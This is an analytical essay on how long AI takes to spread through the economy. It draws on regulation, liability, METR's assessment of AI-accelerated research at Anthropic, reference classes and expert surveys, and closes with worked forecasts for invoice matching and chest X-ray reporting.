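AI's ability to do integration work is the hardest difference to judge, and it could matter most. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general-purpose models had not removed the need to hand-code the rest of a product. That claim now looks much weaker, since the critic reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. But when KPMG connected an AI assistant to its records, most of the effort went into deciding which documents to include. AI can write the software that links two systems in an afternoon, but it can't tell which of two conflicting procedures a firm follows unless the firm has recorded it.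 Programming should therefore become a much cheaper part of integration, while deciding how the work should be done should get cheaper by less.

Start-ups that learned how to reorganise around AI earned far more than other start-ups, so new firms may well lead. But American firms less than a year old employ only about 2% of private-sector workers, so replacing the incumbents would take many years even if every new firm used AI well. New firms also can't ignore the rules for long. Uber began offering rides in 2010, and California wrote regulations for such services in 2013. 23andMe had about six years before the FDA stopped its health reports.

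### Trials, liability and regulation

Medical AI shows how much regulation alone can matter, because companies sell the same software under different rules in different countries. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States. Europe and Australia authorised DermaSensor, a device that checks skin for cancer, three years before the United States did. The article is an opinion piece arguing for looser American rules, and it covers availability rather than use, so it does not show that European patients get more from AI. It does show that a forecast for a medical product can be off by years if it is based on the wrong country.

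Liability stays with whoever deploys the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A more capable model makes fewer such mistakes, but a firm still has to decide who pays for them, and insurers and courts are involved in that decision when the mistake is a missed cancer or a collapsed bridge.

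Some trials are slow because researchers who want to know whether patients survive for five years have to wait five years. AI could shorten the total time by helping them design the study, find patients and analyse the results. Simulated trials might eventually replace some real ones, but only after someone has compared their predictions with what happened to real patients. Regulators can also choose to move faster, as the FDA did with COVID-19 tests.

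### AI research as the easiest case

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than almost anyone else when they use AI in their own research. They get the best models first, they know how to use them, and no regulator has to approve the result. If AI speeds up any complicated work quickly, it should speed up their research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's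 version of a broad benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

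Google reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

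The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things. Google looked at the whole research process and its own capability index, while METR's headline estimate covers only tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. Either way, having AI write most of the code does not speed up research proportionally. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, research would run 1.8 times as fast and take 56% as long. The remaining time probably goes on work that faster coding does not shorten much, such as waiting for training runs and deciding which experiments to run.

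The case also gives a rough minimum for the delay between a useful tool and a measurable effect. The first widely used AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, came out in 2021, about four years before Anthropic's progress sped up. The first AI agents that could handle whole programming tasks came out in early 2025, less than a year before the speedup. The shorter delay is probably the better guide for agents in software, but a hospital or an insurer using the same agents would take longer.

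Wording mattered here too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of that report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Scripps News then widened the claim in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-specified tasks.

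### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. The table applies the lags of four classes to an AI use demonstrated in 2026. Every case in the table succeeded, so the dates apply only if the AI use succeeds too. The cases also start and finish at different points, which makes the dates rough.

| Reference class | Faster case | Slower case | Same lags from 2026 |
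|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer internet services | Home internet, 5 years to about 40% of households | Social networks, 14 years from the first site to half of American adults | 2031–2040 |
| Business software | Office computers, 7 years to 25% of workers | Linux, 21 years from release to adoption by Microsoft | 2033–2047 |
| General-purpose technologies | Electric motors, 8 years to a tenth of factory power | Electric motors, 23 years to half of factory power | 2034–2049 |
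| Regulated diagnostics | Prenatal blood test, 9 years from demonstration to 42% of Dutch pregnancies | Cartridge tests, about 30 years from idea to routine hospital use | 2035–2056 |

The early dates differ by only four years and the late ones by 16, so the choice of class mostly affects how late a date a forecaster should allow for. The spread within each class is also larger than the differences between neighbouring classes. Even social networks, one of the critic's preferred comparisons, took 14 years counting from the first site but only six counting from when 5% of American adults used them.

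Narayanan and his critics could both be using the right reference class for different measures. Consumer internet services are a good comparison for how many people open a chatbot, because opening one is free and needs nobody's permission. Electrification is a better comparison for productivity, because firms have to change how they work before they see gains. Within one sector, the class should match the adoption step that takes longest. For example, an AI system that drafts a doctor's letters belongs with business software, while one that diagnoses her patients belongs with regulated diagnostics, even if both run on the same model.

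A forecaster who cannot decide between two classes should not average their dates. If a use has an even chance of spreading like home internet (2031) or like Linux (2047), the average is 2039, which would be eight years off in either case. The forecaster would be more accurate to give a 50% chance of wide use by the early 2030s and expect a long wait otherwise.

### What expert panels expect

Most expert forecasts about AI concern what it will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Their median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164.

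The 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions is mostly evidence of how much the wording matters. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as including economic deployment, which would make the gap an expert estimate of how long diffusion takes, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues also note that different wordings of the same question can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

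Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the forecasting site Metaculus for a similar problem. Its users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%, but the question defined parity by exam scores in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Few panels have forecast adoption directly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. The share had reached 6.3% by May 2026, according to Bick and colleagues' tracker. If it keeps rising by the same number of points a year, it will be about 13% in late 2030, and if it keeps growing by the same percentage, about 23%. The experts' forecast falls between the two, so it is a reasonable starting point. The same panel expected driverless cars to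 provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, which would need much faster growth from a much smaller base.

Individual forecasters also seem to predict AI's capabilities better than their consequences. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say that Kokotajlo agrees he was mostly wrong about the effects on society. A panel that is right about what AI can do in 2030 could still be far off about who will use it.

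### From the lessons to a forecast

The procedure below puts the evidence on lags into one estimate.

1. Name the measure, including who must use the technology, for how much of their work, and whose figures will settle it.
2. Date the capability from when it becomes reliable enough for that use, which may be years after the first impressive demonstration.
3. List the validation and complementary investment still to come. Give each step a range and note which steps must wait for others.
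4. Add up the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. Shorter steps running alongside it add nothing.
5. Add the time from the first buyers to the level named in step 1, taken from a suitable reference class.
6. Multiply by the chance that the use ever catches on, starting from a base rate.
7. Write down in advance what would change the estimate.

Running steps in parallel saves less time than it seems to. If two steps each have a 50% chance of finishing within two years, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both finish in that time is only 25%.

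One use of AI to forecast is matching a company's supplier invoices to its orders and payments, with staff looking only at the exceptions. The matches are easy to check because the amounts either agree or they don't, and a firm can test the system on last year's records. The measure is the date when a fifth of American firms with at least 250 employees handle most of their invoices this way. A second use is reporting on chest X-rays that no radiologist reads. The measure is the date when a fifth of American chest X-rays are reported this way.

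The table gives a middle estimate in years for each step, with a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. All the numbers are assumptions except two middle estimates for X-rays. The one year for clearance is typical for a new type of device, and the 5.7 years for payment is the median time Medicare took to give new technologies nominal coverage. The three-year upper end for clearance matches DermaSensor's delay.

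| Step | Invoices | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable enough product | 0 (0–1) | 1 (0–3) |
| Proof that it works | 0.5 (0.25–1), alongside set-up | 3 (2–5) |
| Regulatory clearance | None | 1 (0.5–3) |
| Agreement to pay | None | 5.7 (3–9) |
| Set-up, contracts and insurance | 1 (0.5–2) | 2 (1–4), alongside payment |
| Spread to a fifth of the market | 3 (1.5–6) | 5 (3–10) |
| Longest chain | 4 (2.4–7.3) | 15.7 (12–22.6) |
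| Date, from December 2026 | End of 2030 (2029–2034) | 2042 (2038–2049) |

The ranges for the longest chain are narrower than the sums of the individual ranges, because the steps are unlikely to all go badly at once. The individual ranges can be combined by squaring the distance from each step's middle estimate to the end of its range, adding the squares and taking the square root. This method assumes the delays are independent, but a scandal that made regulators cautious would probably make insurers cautious too, so the true range for X-rays is wider.

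These dates assume that the technology eventually succeeds. If invoice matching has an 80% chance of ever reaching a fifth of large firms, the chance that it does so by the end of 2030 is 80% of a half, or 40%. If X-rays have a 50% chance of eventual success, the chance of success by 2042 is 25%. Both success rates are assumptions, and a forecaster who gave only the dates would leave them out.

Faster AI progress makes little difference to either forecast. If it halved the wait for a reliable X-ray system, that forecast would shorten by six months out of nearly sixteen years. The invoice forecast would not change, because the table assumes that a good enough product already exists. The invoice forecast depends much more on the reference class. If firms took seven years, as offices did with computers, instead of three, the date would slip from 2030 to 2034.

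Payment makes the biggest difference to the X-ray forecast. In August 2014 the FDA approved Cologuard, a stool test for altered DNA from colon cancers, and Medicare proposed to cover it the same day, because the two agencies had reviewed the evidence in parallel. If that happened here, the chain would shorten to 12 years and the forecast date would move to the end of 2038. The chain would shorten by 3.7 years rather than 5.7 because hospitals would still need two years for contracts and insurance, which would then be the step causing the delay.

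Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such triggers in advance, including AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a good reason to revise the forecast date of a capability, but neither would be much evidence about payment or contracts. According to a commenter in the online discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Assistants of roughly that kind are now on sale, but the reported trigger includes no specific tasks or success rate, so nobody can say whether they meet it.

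A useful trigger for revising the invoice forecast would be auditors accepting accounts in which nobody had checked the routine matches. That would justify moving the date earlier by a year or more. For X-rays, the trigger would be a malpractice insurer offering hospitals ordinary cover for scans that no doctor had read. Insurers set prices from records of past mistakes, so such an offer would mean the insurer had seen enough evidence to trust the system with its own money at stake.
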